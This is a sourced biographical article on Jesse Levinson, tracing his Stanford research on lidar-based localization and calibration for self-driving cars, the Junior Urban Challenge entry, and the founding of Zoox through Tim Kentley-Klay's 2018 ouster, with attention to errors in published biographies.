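# Jesse Levinson: from Stanford's self-driving car research to chief technology officer of Zoox

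## Levinson's career in outline and the sources for it

Jesse Levinson is an American computer scientist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary in Foster City, California. Zoox builds and runs robotaxis, which carry passengers for hire without a human driver. Before Zoox, Levinson was a researcher at Stanford University, where he worked on Junior, a Volkswagen Passat that a Stanford team converted to drive itself. His doctoral thesis there is largely about how such a car can work out where it is.

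He earned his first degree at Princeton, graduating summa cum laude, according to Computer History Museum's *Jesse Levinson*. The standard biographies omit the year, but it was probably 2005. Science Service's *The Intel International Science and Engineering Fair Finalist Directory* (2000) lists him as a 16-year-old high-school junior, in the third year of four. On the usual timetable he would have left school in 2001 and finished a four-year degree in 2005, though a gap year or an early finish would change the date.

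Levinson's doctorate is better documented. Stanford's library record for his thesis, *Automatic laser calibration, mapping, and localization for autonomous vehicles* (2011), lists a 2011 doctorate in computer science, with Sebastian Thrun, the first director of Google's self-driving car programme, as primary adviser. Levinson stayed at Stanford for postdoctoral research and in 2014 founded Zoox with Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer. He kept his post after Amazon bought the company in 2020. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) gives his title as co-founder and chief technology officer, and the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN quoted him as Zoox's co-founder on 4 December 2026 in *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026).

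### Two projects outside self-driving cars

The 2000 directory lists finalists at the International Science and Engineering Fair, a competition for school students that Intel then sponsored. Levinson's entry was a computer simulation. Vargas, in *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, gives its title as "Computer Simulated Evolution of Behavior" and says it explored how contrasting personalities live side by side, including which of them cooperate, which put their own interests first, and what happens when they clash. That sounds like a familiar type of model in which simulated creatures with different strategies meet repeatedly, and successful strategies leave more copies of themselves. Vargas does not describe the simulation's rules, though, so the resemblance may be loose.

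Vargas was writing up a 2025 conversation between Levinson and Maya Ajmera, president of the Society for Science, which runs the fair. Levinson told Ajmera that he had perhaps picked "something very complicated", and that he was attracted by combining ideas from several scientific fields into something that made sense. He said that approach has guided his career. He was recalling his teenage motives after 25 years, and such recollections are often neater than the motives were.

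The project won a Grand Award at the 2000 fair. Science Service lists it in Behavioral and Social Sciences, under the shorter title "Computer-Simulated Evolution". Vargas calls the category psychology, but the fair had no category of that name. Intel announced at the time that the $5,000 award for the best project in Behavioral and Social Sciences had gone to another student, for a study of social pressure and musical taste.

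The other early project was a phone app, Pro HDR. HDR stands for "high dynamic range". A camera uses a single exposure for the whole picture, so in a photograph of a friend in front of a bright window, either the window turns white or the face goes dark, depending on the exposure. AppAdvice's *Pro HDR* (2010) explains the remedy, which is to take more than one shot at different exposure settings and blend them. Pro HDR used two. Because a hand-held phone moves a little between shots, the software had to align the pictures before merging them. CreativePro lists among the app's features an alignment algorithm that did this for full-size images in seconds. A successor, Pro HDR X, blended three shots.

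The biographies say Levinson "co-created" the app Pro HDR, but they do not name the other creator, and the reviewers mention only the publisher, eyeApps LLC. World Economic Forum's *Jesse Levinson* reports more than a million buyers since 2009. Several other biographies give the same figure in nearly the same words, which suggests that many organisers copied one company text, so the repetition is not further evidence. The same text calls Pro HDR the first app of its kind for smartphones. Engadget's *Pro HDR X is a solid advance in High Dynamic Range photography* (2014), by a reviewer who had covered the original, describes the original as "among the first", which is the safer claim.

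### How a self-driving car finds its place on the road

Most of Levinson's research concerns localization, which means working out a vehicle's position on a map, in his work to within centimetres.

Satellite positioning can be too inaccurate to keep a car in its lane. A receiver works out its distance from several satellites by the time their signals take to arrive. On a street between tall buildings, some signals bounce off a wall first, which lengthens their path and can put the computed position off by several metres. This can make the dot on a phone map sit on the wrong side of the street. The error hardly matters to somebody on foot, but a car has less room for it. A wide American lane measures about 3.7 metres and a Passat about 1.8, so a Passat in the exact middle has a little under a metre to spare on each side. An error of two metres would put it in the next lane or on the pavement.

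In *Vehicle Localization*, a set of university lecture slides, Kerner (2015) puts the required localization accuracy at decimetres or better, and adds parking garages to the places where satellites don't help. Carmakers can supplement satellite positioning with motion sensors and a count of wheel turns, but Kerner judges that combination inadequate too.

Levinson's work relies on lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to measure distance and build a 3D picture of its surroundings. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If an echo returns after 200 billionths of a second, the pulse has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. The spinning sensor on Stanford's car made millions of these measurements every second. By comparing them with a map from an earlier drive, the software can locate the car far more precisely than it could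 with satellite positioning alone.

All this depends on calibration, which means finding the corrections that make a sensor's readings accurate and consistent with those of other sensors. If the software has the direction of one laser beam wrong by half a degree, a point plotted at 50 metres will be some 44 centimetres out of place, or nearly half the spare room on one side of the lane. A lidar can have dozens of beams, and the software needs the correct angle for each one, as well as for the mounting of the whole unit on the car. Levinson wrote in the thesis abstract that doing this by hand is "unreasonably tedious" and generally inaccurate.

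Zoox designed its robotaxi from scratch, without driver's controls, rather than adding sensors and computers to an ordinary car. Such a vehicle is usually called a purpose-built robotaxi. The Zoox vehicle drives equally well in either direction and has what Vargas calls carriage-style seating.

### What each kind of record can show

Research papers document Levinson's years at Stanford. The main sources for the founding and growth of Zoox are company statements, biographies and interviews. For the period after its vehicles reached public roads, there are also regulators' files and figures about the service.

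A research paper explains how a method works and how it did in a test, but who did which part is much harder to tell. Stanford AI Lab lists 25 authors for the 2008 journal paper on Junior. Michael Montemerlo is first, Thrun is last, and the 23 between them are in alphabetical order, so Levinson is fifteenth because of his surname. The author list of "Towards Fully Autonomous Driving", a 2011 paper on Stanford's later research car, is better evidence of his role. Jennifer Dolson's Stanford web page gives 16 names, again with Thrun last and the middle in alphabetical order, but Levinson is first, out of alphabetical order. By convention, the first author is whoever led the work or the writing. This is decent evidence that he had a leading part in the group by 2011, though it doesn't show which algorithms were his own.

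Even Levinson's thesis, which names him as sole author, does not fully separate his work from his colleagues', since its abstract uses "we" throughout. Kerner's slides credit one of his central methods, localization against a laser map, to a paper by Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun.

Interviews and company biographies are valuable because they are often the only source for why Levinson did something, but as self-description they are less reliable on the size of projects and the order of events. In May 2017 he and Kentley-Klay gave a talk at Stanford, which the university's entrepreneurship programme, STVP, published as *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone*. In the transcript, *Tim Kentley-Klay* (2017), Levinson recalls working at Stanford on "a really small team". The team was surely small compared with a carmaker's engineering department, but the Junior paper lists 25 authors.

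He also told that audience that he had come to Stanford "in large part" because the university had started working on self-driving cars. Vargas dates his interest to a later event, the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in a mock town with traffic, run by the US defence research agency. The two accounts could just about both be true, since the race may have turned an existing interest into a career. But Levinson's own words in 2017 are more direct evidence of what first motivated him than Vargas's paraphrase.

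Regulatory and service records can be precise about vehicles, dates and places, and they do not depend on anybody's memory, but they describe the company rather than Levinson. Popa (2026), in *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*, reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis in the summer of 2026 over a fire scene. According to the Computer History Museum's biography, which dates from before the sale to Amazon, Levinson was responsible for overseeing the company's software, artificial intelligence, computing and sensing. If that division of duties still held, a fault in the driving software would fall within his area, but this would not mean that he wrote the faulty part. Zoox had about 2,200 employees in 2023. Likewise, a good safety figure for the fleet would not be his personal achievement.

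### Errors in the published biographies

These distinctions matter more because many short biographies of Levinson contain mistakes, and respectable institutions have published some of the worst.

Sources disagree about where Levinson earned his doctorate. According to the World Economic Forum, he "graduated summa cum laude from Princeton University and completed" his doctorate and postdoctoral work under Thrun at Stanford. MIT Technology Review's *Jesse Levinson*, a speaker page, has almost the same sentence, but says he graduated from Princeton "where he completed" the doctorate, leaving only the postdoctoral work at Stanford. This looks like an editing error. HumanX's *Jesse Levinson*, a page for a 2025 conference, repeats the faulty sentence word for word, so the two pages should not count as independent evidence. The thesis record confirms that the doctorate was from Stanford, where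 Levinson submitted his dissertation to the computer science department.

Digital Podcast dates Levinson's Stanford doctorate to 2007, four years too early, possibly by confusing it with the year of the Urban Challenge. Society for Science's *Jesse Levinson* gives no year but incorrectly places his work on the race after the doctorate. He was still a doctoral student when Junior raced. The thesis abstract alone shows the order of events, because one of the algorithms it describes is the one the car had used in the Urban Challenge.

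Stanford's car, Junior, came second in the Urban Challenge, according to a teammate who worked on its controls and whose account appears in Stanford AI Lab's *Past Research*. STVP's *Jesse Levinson*, a page on a Stanford site, instead credits him with algorithms for "Stanford's winning entry". The Junior paper's title calls the car only "The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge". The error probably comes from the phrase "$1M-winning entry", which appears in other biographies, including the Computer History Museum's. The phrase is literally true, since the prize was $1 million for second place and $2 million for first, but it is easy to misread and becomes false if an editor drops the amount.

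The sources also differ, more subtly, on his role at Stanford after the race. STVP and the Computer History Museum say he went on to lead the self-driving team's research efforts, while the World Economic Forum says he led the team itself for five years. Junior raced in late 2007 and Zoox dates from July 2014, so five years would fit only if he took charge by the middle of 2009, about two years before he finished his doctorate. That is possible, and it is consistent with his being listed as first author in 2011. The claim that he led the research efforts is narrower and better supported.

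The description of a January 2025 podcast episode, TechCrunch's *The future of AI on wheels, according to Jesse Levinson from Zoox* (2025), also misstates his title at Zoox, introducing him as co-founder and chief executive. The chief executive was Aicha Evans. GeekWire had already named her in that role in 2021, and Levinson as chief technology officer.

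## What the Stanford papers show: Junior and the doctoral research

Levinson was working on localization before the Urban Challenge. In August 2006, probably about a year after he left Princeton, he applied for a patent with Thrun and Michael Montemerlo, who later led the software work on Junior. The US patent office published the application in 2008, with a misprint in the title, as *Pobabilistic Methods for Mapping and Localization in Arbitrary Outdoor Environments*. In the proposed method, a person would first drive along a road in a car that recorded its position and scanned its surroundings with lasers. Software would then turn the recording into a map for later cars to use.

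The result is a reflectivity map, a grid that stores how brightly each small patch of ground reflects infrared laser light. It looks much like a black-and-white photograph of the road taken from straight above. Lane markings stand out because paint reflects more than asphalt. The image has no shadows because the lasers supply their own light.

Satellite errors make it hard to draw such a map consistently. If a car passes the same junction twice and its receiver is a metre out on the second pass, the map will show every lane line twice. Averaging more readings does not remove the error, because much of it comes from atmospheric conditions that change slowly, so successive readings tend to be wrong in the same direction. Levinson and colleagues therefore treated the error as a bias that drifts, with each moment's bias equal to, say, 0.999999 times the previous one plus a small random change.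 The software looks for stretches that the car drove more than once and calculates the shift that would align the two images of the ground. It then adjusts the whole recorded route to fit those shifts, while staying as close as possible to the data from the wheels and motion sensors.

*Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun, 2007) reported tests of this approach five months before the race. The map had a resolution of 5 centimetres. The researchers located the car on it with a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses about the position and drops those that fit the sensor readings badly. They reported accuracy of around 10 centimetres, with tests in bad weather, in dense traffic and without satellite signals.

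### The race of November 2007

Junior could not use any of this in the Urban Challenge, because the rules prohibited teams from driving the course beforehand. According to DARPA's archived account, each team received a file of road coordinates two days before the race and the list of checkpoints five minutes before the start.

Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the qualifying event and 11 raced on 3 November 2007, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. They shared the streets with 30 cars driven by professionals. Six teams finished. Junior came second to Boss, Carnegie Mellon University's car. It won $1 million, according to the Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log*. Junior covered 55.96 miles at an average of 13.7 miles per hour.

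Accounts differ on which car crossed the finish line first. DARPA's archived page lists Junior arriving at 1:43 pm and Boss a minute later, while its current page lists Boss at 1:43 and Junior nineteen minutes later. The Stanford log, which the team updated that afternoon, also lists Junior first, so the archived page is probably right. The nineteen-minute gap may come from confusion with the official times, in which Boss beat Junior by about that much. DARPA judged the cars on time and driving, so the order of arrival did not decide the prize.

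In *Junior*, the team's 2008 paper, Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues describe the car's equipment. A spinning lidar with 64 lasers, mounted on the roof, detected obstacles in all directions. Other lasers covered its blind spots or pointed at the road surface, and five radars helped detect moving vehicles. A satellite receiver, motion sensors and a wheel counter together located the car, typically to within a metre, which is too imprecise to keep it in a lane.

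Levinson's part is easier to identify from other documents. Stanford University's list of team roles names him as one of four people responsible for "static localization and mapping", along with Dirk Haehnel, Hendrik Dahlkamp and David Stavens. Other people handled moving objects, planning and control. Levinson's thesis presents the localization algorithm from the race as part of his doctoral work. That algorithm is therefore the part of Junior that can best be attributed to him, though he may not have written all of it.

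The algorithm had to deal with small errors in both the car's estimated position and DARPA's road file. The team had already spent three hours correcting the file by hand against an aerial photograph, adding roughly 400 points to the original 629. The software handled the remaining errors by estimating how far the car was to the left or right of where the satellite system put it.

It did this with a histogram filter, which divides the possible sideways offsets into narrow slots and gives each a probability. As the car moves, the lasers pick up bright stripes on the asphalt and the edges of curbs. The filter raises the probability of an offset that would put the stripes where the road file has lane markings, and lowers the probability of one that would put a curb in the middle of the driving lane. After a few metres, most of the probability usually gathers around one offset.

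The method did not correct the car's position along the road. A lane line looks the same for a long way, so it is little help in working out how far along the road the car is. Between junctions, an error of a metre forwards or backwards also matters much less than an error of a metre sideways.

Montemerlo and colleagues show a test run in which the correction was about 80 centimetres. Without it, Junior's wheels would have been on the centre line. Corrections of a metre or more were common in the race, and Levinson wrote in his thesis abstract that the car finished the course "without a single localization failure". The team found two poor decisions in its records, neither of them a localization failure. Junior turned left too close in front of another robot, which the team attributed to a setting for safe merging distances. It also once began to pull up beside a car that was waiting at a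 stop sign, which the team attributed to the difficulty of telling a waiting car from a parked one.

### Laser maps that allow for change

After the race, the group was free to map roads in advance again. In *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (2010), Levinson and Thrun returned to the reflectivity map and tried to make it work on streets that had changed since the mapping drive. The 2007 software kept only the laser readings it classified as flat road surface. The new version kept the other readings too and recorded how much the readings varied.

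The procedure starts, as before, by aligning repeated drives over the same streets. It then calibrates the brightness readings of the roof lidar, because its 64 beams can return different readings from the same patch of asphalt. Levinson and Thrun drove once through ordinary streets, without a test target, and noted which beams had hit each patch of ground. If the other beams read 95 on average wherever beam 12 reads 80, the software replaces every 80 from beam 12 with 95. It does the same for all 64 beams and all 256 possible readings, which gives a table of 16,384 corrections that later drives can reuse.

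The software then divides the ground into cells 15 centimetres square and stores the average brightness of each cell and the spread of the readings around that average. Bare asphalt gives nearly the same reading every time, so its spread is small. A cell that other cars drove across during mapping has readings from both asphalt and bodywork, which makes its spread large.

To find its position later, the car builds a small grid of the same kind from its live scans. The software slides this grid over the map in 15-centimetre steps, within a few metres of the satellite position, and scores every placement. For a single cell the score is

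exp(−(m − z)² / (2(s_m + s_z)²))

where m is the brightness in the map, z is the brightness the sensor has just measured, and s_m and s_z are their spreads. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows.

When the map and the sensor differ by 20 in a cell, the score depends on the two spreads. If they add up to 10, the exponent is −400/200, or −2, and the score is 0.14. If they add up to 40, the exponent is −0.125 and the score is 0.88. The same mismatch therefore counts heavily against a placement on clean asphalt and hardly at all where traffic has made the map's readings vary widely. The software multiplies the scores of all the cells, so the gap widens quickly. Ten cells at 0.14 give a placement a score of about two in a billion, while ten at 0.88 give it 0.29.

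The formula penalizes a mismatch somewhat less than the textbook formula for comparing two uncertain measurements, which adds the squares of the spreads. With both spreads at 5, the textbook formula would give the same mismatch a score of 0.02 instead of 0.14.

Multiplying scores treats every cell as separate evidence, but one badly calibrated beam can affect hundreds of cells at once. Levinson and Thrun therefore raised each score to a power below 1, which pulls it towards 1 and helps prevent overconfident estimates. They also set a minimum for the combined spread to avoid trouble on newly repainted roads, where the old map and the new scan could each be very consistent and still disagree.

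The software combines the result with the satellite reading and its own previous estimate, then sends the steering system a single position ten times a second. To calculate that position, Levinson and Thrun used an average of the candidate cells, weighted towards the likelier ones. If the software chose only the best-scoring cell, the answer could flip from one moment to the next when two cells had nearly equal scores, and the car might start to weave. A plain average of all the candidates is steadier but drifts towards the middle of the search area.

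### How well it worked

For the main test they mapped a large city block in July and drove round it three times in September, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. The new method cut the satellite system's sideways error from 66 centimetres to 9 and its lengthwise error from 87 centimetres to 12. These figures are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors. Most of the satellite system's lengthwise error was in one direction, about 75 centimetres on average, perhaps because a wheel sensor or the satellite signal was consistently off during one of the drives.

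Levinson and Thrun checked the live method against an alignment of the July and September drives that they computed afterwards, using more than 100 times as much data. They had no independently surveyed positions to compare with. Their check fairly tests whether the fast method finds the same match as a slow and thorough one, but both rely on readings from the same lidar, so it would not reveal an error common to the two. The 9 centimetres is best read as the car's error relative to its map, which is the error that matters most for steering if the car also takes its lanes from that map.

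They also let the car steer itself round a four-mile loop near a campus, in rush-hour traffic, with speed limits of up to 40 miles per hour and lanes as narrow as 10 feet. A lane that narrow leaves a Passat about 60 centimetres on each side, less than the typical error of the satellite system alone. The car completed the loop at the first attempt without anyone taking over the steering. It then drove several hundred miles on urban roads without a localization failure. That was a strong result for a research car in 2010, though a few hundred miles is far too short to reveal rare faults.

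The paper acknowledged that severe weather or a large enough change to the street could still make the method fail. The map was also flat, with no information about the height of walls, poles or buildings. That information could have helped when snow or fresh asphalt hid the road markings.

### Calibration and traffic lights

The race had been a simplified version of city driving. In *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (2011), Levinson, Askeland and colleagues note that it had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, that the roads were wide, and that the organisers could stop a car whenever things became difficult. The organisers paused Junior for a total of 78 minutes. The paper summarises what the Stanford group had done about these gaps in the three years since.

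One of Levinson's contributions was a way to calibrate the roof lidar's geometry, meaning the angle and distance response of each beam and the position of the whole unit on the car. The method assumes only that the points a lidar sees mostly lie on continuous surfaces. If the software has one beam's angle wrong, that beam's points will float in front of or behind a wall that the neighbouring beams place correctly. The software adds up

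w × (n · (p − m))²

over all the points, where p is a point from one beam, m is the nearest point from a neighbouring beam, and n is the direction at right angles to the surface at m. The part in brackets measures how far p lies off that surface. The weight w is 1 for points that are close together and 0 for the rest, so that a lamp post does not get pulled towards the wall behind it. The software then keeps adjusting the beams to make the total as small as it can.

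Levinson and colleagues reached an accurate calibration from ten seconds of driving, even when the starting angles were far off. A similar search replaced measurement by hand and found the lidar's position on the car to within a centimetre.

Detecting traffic lights required a camera, since a lidar does not register colour. Searching the whole picture for a red light would be slow and would turn up brake lights and shop signs, so the group recorded the location of every traffic light in advance. The software used the car's position to work out which small part of the picture to search. Within that area it looked for the shape of a traffic light, combined the evidence from several frames and read the colour at the most likely spot. Where a junction had more than one light for the same lane, the software combined its readings of them, which helped when a lorry blocked one from view.

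The overview describes the system's remaining limitations. The software for recognising pedestrians, cyclists and cars was about 98 per cent accurate, but only once it had correctly separated an object from its surroundings. It could miss a pedestrian pressing a crossing button, because it merged the person with the pole. A safety driver sat behind the wheel on every trip, and the car could not drive for hours without someone occasionally taking over. The car's sensors were worth several hundred thousand dollars.

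By 2013 Levinson and Thrun were working on a calibration problem that arises while a car is in use. A camera records colour and a lidar measures distance. Software that combines them needs the exact position of one relative to the other, so even a small knock to the camera can misalign their data. Earlier methods could correct this only afterwards, often with special targets.

*Automatic Online Calibration of Cameras and Lasers* (Levinson and Thrun, 2013) describes a way to check the sensors' calibration during the drive. The software measures how well the camera and laser data line up, then tries small changes to the assumed angles and positions. The calibration is good if every change makes the match worse, while any improvement means something has moved. In their experiments, the software detected every sudden shift of more than a quarter of a degree or 10 centimetres within a second of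 its happening, and it tracked gradual rotation with an average error of a tenth of a degree.

These results are all more than a decade old. Levinson and Thrun wrote rules by hand to match scans to maps and cameras to lidars. Researchers have since trained neural networks to do much of this matching.

### Did Levinson lead the team for five years?

A biography published by Veloz, an electric-vehicle organisation that lists Levinson on its board, repeats the claim that for five years he led the self-driving car team, not only its research.

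Levinson did not lead the team in 2007. Stanford's list of roles gives Thrun as the overall lead and Montemerlo as the software lead. By 2011 the group had changed. Only six of the 25 people credited on the Junior paper are also among the 16 credited on the overview, and Montemerlo is not one of them. Levinson, who is listed first on the overview, was by then one of the few people left from the race. Thrun had also taken on Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009, and this may have left more of the daily work at Stanford to somebody else. That would fit Levinson starting to lead the team in 2009, and therefore the five years, but the evidence is circumstantial.

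The overview's references also suggest how the group divided its research. Levinson is the first author of the earlier papers on calibration, localization and traffic lights, the subjects of his thesis. Alex Teichman is the first author of the paper on recognising objects, and Levinson is the second. Moritz Werling and others wrote the paper on planning the car's path, without Levinson. So Levinson did a large share of the group's work on sensing and mapping, while colleagues led other parts. Thrun was still the last author of the 2011 overview and the 2013 paper, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. If Levinson did run the team for five years, he probably did so under Thrun, as his senior student and then as a postdoctoral researcher.

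## What company and press accounts show: Zoox from its founding to its sale

Zoox was Tim Kentley-Klay's idea, and he worked on it for more than a year before he met Levinson. Kentley-Klay was an animator and director of television commercials in Melbourne, with a degree in communication design. In 2012 he came across a blog post about Google's self-driving cars. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's July 2018 profile, *$800 Million Says a Self-Driving Car Looks Like This*, he considered these a half-measure because Google had mounted its sensors on other companies' cars.

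He set up an Australian company, Zoox Pty, and took his plans for a driverless taxi to universities, technology companies and carmakers. By the Los Angeles Auto Show in late 2013, he was talking about a car with four matching corners, according to IEEE Spectrum's May 2015 investigation, *Meet Zoox, the Robo-Taxi Start-up Taking on Google and Uber*. The basic shape of the vehicle was therefore his before Levinson was involved. The usual founding date, 29 July 2014, is the day the American company was incorporated.

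Kentley-Klay gave a talk at Google in June 2013, and Google offered him a job, which he turned down. The following April he waited outside the home of Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the Google project, until Levandowski came back from work. Levandowski mentioned Levinson, a man at Stanford whom Google badly wanted but had never managed to hire. Bloomberg Businessweek describes Levinson as a graduate student at the time, but he had finished his doctorate three years earlier.

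Levinson gave his side in the May 2017 talk at Stanford, transcribed in full in Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone [Entire Talk]* (2017). He said he had stayed at the university because neither Google nor the carmakers seemed to know what product they were working towards. He first thought Kentley-Klay's plan was "probably nuts", but an hour's conversation changed his mind. He did not tell the audience that he had also hired a private investigator, who looked into Kentley-Klay and found a couple of speeding tickets.

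Most of this story comes from the two founders. Levandowski backed up one part of it, telling Bloomberg Businessweek why Google had wanted to hire Kentley-Klay. Blackbird, an Australian venture capital firm, provides some support for the date. It told its own investors in November 2014 that it had spent six months getting to know both men, so they were probably working together by about May. Smaller details are less reliable. In the same 2017 talk, Levinson recalled getting the road file for the Urban Challenge the night before the race, a day later than in DARPA's archived account.

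### Who did what

Kentley-Klay became chief executive and Levinson chief technology officer, a post that Zoox confirmed on its Facebook page in November 2014. Harris reported in *Secretive Robotaxi Startup Zoox Prepares for Real-World Testing*, a 2017 article based partly on public records, that Zoox obtained a ten-year, royalty-free, exclusive licence to Stanford's self-driving software, which Levinson had helped to write. Members of his Stanford group joined him at Zoox. Thrun told IEEE Spectrum that Levinson had in recent years been "the driving force behind Stanford's self-driving car activities". This supports the claim that Levinson led the team better than any of the biographies do, though Thrun gave no dates and was praising a former student.

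At Zoox, Levinson oversaw the software, computing and sensors, while Kentley-Klay handled the design and much of the pitching to investors. The division was not strict. Levinson described three-hour technical arguments in which Kentley-Klay was "sometimes frustratingly good at keeping up". Kentley-Klay said that Levinson would tell him how strongly he objected to something, from not strongly to very strongly, and that the two seldom held very strong opposing views.

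Other people did much of the design. Car Design News' *How autonomy reshapes vehicle design* credits a small design team that worked closely with the engineers. The running gear of the first test vehicle came from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, which had built a research car with a motor, steering and brakes in each wheel. Zoox bought one, and several KTH researchers later joined the company.

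### The case for a new vehicle

The founders started by assuming that nobody in the vehicle would ever have to drive it, so it would need no steering wheel, pedals, instrument panel, mirrors or windscreen wipers. Because no driver has to face forwards, the passengers can sit opposite each other, and neither end of the vehicle has to be the front. Its electric motors let it pull into a space in one direction and leave in the other without turning round.

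Symmetry was also supposed to save engineering work. In Kentley-Klay's early plan, each corner had its own motor, battery and computer, so the company would design and test one quarter of a car and build it four times. The car would also still have three motors if one failed.

Levinson's argument was more about the sensors. Zoox put a cluster of cameras, radar and lidar at each of the top four corners, and he told GeekWire in 2021 that every cluster had a 270-degree field of view. The vehicle's body blocks the remaining quarter, which is different for each corner. Anything some distance away is therefore in view of three clusters, and of at least two if one fails. Designers of an ordinary car have to fit sensors around a shape meant to let a human driver see out.

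Zoox also intended to own its vehicles and sell rides, since a private car stands idle about 96 per cent of the time. Kentley-Klay expected a robotaxi to work 16 hours a day all year and cover 100,000 to 130,000 miles, an average of 17 to 22 miles per hour, which is reasonable for a city. That distance is at least twice the yearly mileage of a New York taxi, and Levinson said that carmakers do not build cars to cover 100,000 miles a year for four years. A company that owns the fleet can replace computers and sensors as they go out of date and pay for constant software updates out of its fares, whereas a carmaker is paid only once for each car.

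The last part of the case was control of the whole system. Levinson compared Zoox to Apple, which designed the iPhone's hardware and software together instead of writing a new operating system for somebody else's phone. A company has to show that its vehicle stays safe when parts fail, and in 2021 Levinson also argued that this is easier if the company has designed all the parts to work together. He conceded that most people thought Zoox had taken the harder route. Zoox wrote its own driving software but bought sensors, computers, batteries and motors from suppliers where it could.

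### The case against it

Levandowski, who counted both founders as friends, called building the car "overly complicated, and the wrong way to go". Zoox would have to match Waymo, formerly Google's project, at self-driving software, Tesla at electric vehicles and Uber at running a ride service, and failing at any one of these could ruin the company.

The fullest discussion is by Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who had argued about the plan with Kentley-Klay since 2013. Templeton (2018), in *Is the Zoox plan for a custom car the path to robotaxi domination?*, accepted that a new vehicle would be very expensive but worried more about how long it would take. Preparing a design for mass production and proving it safe takes years, even for an experienced carmaker. A rival could start with existing cars, get its software working and win over a city's passengers, then bring in a purpose-built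 vehicle.

Templeton also doubted that some of the advantages were worth much. He argued that a self-driving car with an ordinary front and back can reverse easily, so it hardly needs to be symmetrical. Spare motors help less if the company can send another taxi within two minutes, though backups for brakes and other safety equipment still matter. Face-to-face seats are sociable, but some passengers dislike travelling backwards. He asked how much nicer the cabin would be than the back of the minivans Waymo was using. He saw value in a vehicle built for a taxi's working life, with seats, panels and computers that mechanics could replace easily, and he left open which approach would win.

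He was right about how long it would take. Zoox had planned to start its service in 2020 but did not open one to the public until September 2025, in Las Vegas. When it reached San Francisco that November, Waymo was already charging for driverless rides there in adapted cars. The delay does not show that the vehicle was a bad idea. If passengers strongly prefer it, or if it lasts much longer than an adapted car, Zoox could still partly catch up with Waymo.

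### The Highlanders

Zoox's prototypes were not street legal, but it could test them on private roads at its first base, a disused fire station at the SLAC particle accelerator laboratory in Menlo Park. To test in real traffic, it needed ordinary cars and a state permit. It had the permit by March 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Zoox began with one Lexus and by 2017 had five Toyota Highlanders. Engineers took over the cars' electronics, mounted cameras and lasers on the outside and put large computers in the back. A safety driver sat at the wheel.

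Using adapted cars let Levinson's teams develop the software while others worked on the vehicle. It also meant Zoox depended for several years on the kind of car its founders criticised.

Journalists who rode in the Highlanders came away impressed. Claims Journal's *Zoox Gives First Look at Startup's Mysterious Robo-Taxi* (2017) describes a drive in San Francisco with two staff in the front seats, neither of whom had to intervene. The Bloomberg Businessweek reporter rode about 40 miles in May 2018, including on city streets and a motorway, and saw the car stop in time when a lorry cut across two lanes. But Zoox arranged these rides, and a single trip is too short to show how often the software would make a dangerous mistake. A passenger who rode in one of the company's own prototypes in 2016 told Harris that the vehicle had no shell and that the technology "was not that impressive".

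Zoox relied heavily on simulation to find rare mistakes. Levinson explained in 2017 that a car that has seen ten million other cars learns little from the next one. The useful cases are the strange ones, in which two or three things often go wrong at once, such as a sensor failing just as an unfamiliar object appears in the road. Waymo had driven a few million miles and, by his account, publicly mentioned only a few dozen very odd events. Zoox therefore built computer models of cities that produced artificial camera, lidar and radar readings, and ran its complete driving software on them. It still collected real data, which 150 people labelled full time. By 2018 the company had a computer with 1,000 high-end graphics chips, which Levinson thought might be the largest supercomputer at any start-up.

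Levinson told Bloomberg Businessweek that a car could now work out its sensors' positions to within 2 millimetres and their angles to within a hundredth of a degree. The angular figure is ten times finer than the average error in his 2013 calibration paper with Thrun. Such an improvement in five years is plausible with better sensors and a large engineering team, but the newer figure comes from an interview, with no description of a test.

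### Money and the removal of Kentley-Klay

The first investors put in $1.3 million in late 2014, including $500,000 from Blackbird. Blackbird's *Investment Notes* (2018) reproduces the memorandum that explained the investment to the firm's backers. Blackbird had previously invested only in software, and it called the valuation "astronomical" but failed to negotiate it down. It expected a working prototype within two years and a launch within six, with people in a control centre taking over remotely when a vehicle met something it could not handle.

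Investors put more than $200 million into Zoox during 2016, valuing it at about $1.55 billion. The company then raised a further $50 million, which brought the total to $290 million, according to Robohub. In July 2018 it raised another $500 million at a valuation of $3.2 billion, for a total of about $800 million. By then Zoox had more than 500 employees and no product on sale.

On 22 August 2018, weeks after that investment, the board dismissed Kentley-Klay. He wrote on Twitter that it had done so "without a warning, cause or right of reply", and accused the directors of choosing fear and "a little money in hand" over progress. Zoox made no public statement. Unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Why Zoox suddenly fired its CEO* (2018) said that the board had found him abrasive and uncompromising, and that the dismissal did not involve fraud or sexual harassment. New and prospective investors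 had raised concerns about him while Zoox was seeking money. His removal was apparently not a written condition of the deal, but the talks were the deciding factor.

The two accounts are compatible, because a board can lose patience with a chief executive over several months and still dismiss him without formal notice. One of the unnamed sources accepted that this might have happened. Zoox then kept to the plan for its own vehicle and ride service, which counts somewhat against the charge that the directors had lost their nerve. Levinson told GeekWire in 2021 that "very little has changed" since 2014.

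Levinson was one of the directors. The board voted to remove Kentley-Klay, according to a person quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless vehicle start-up Zoox suddenly fires its CEO* (2018). Templeton's *Tim Kentley-Klay suddenly ousted from Zoox* (2018) says the other directors, including Levinson, were unanimous. Templeton wrote that he had no specific details of the firing, so his account may be second-hand, but Levinson probably voted to remove his co-founder.

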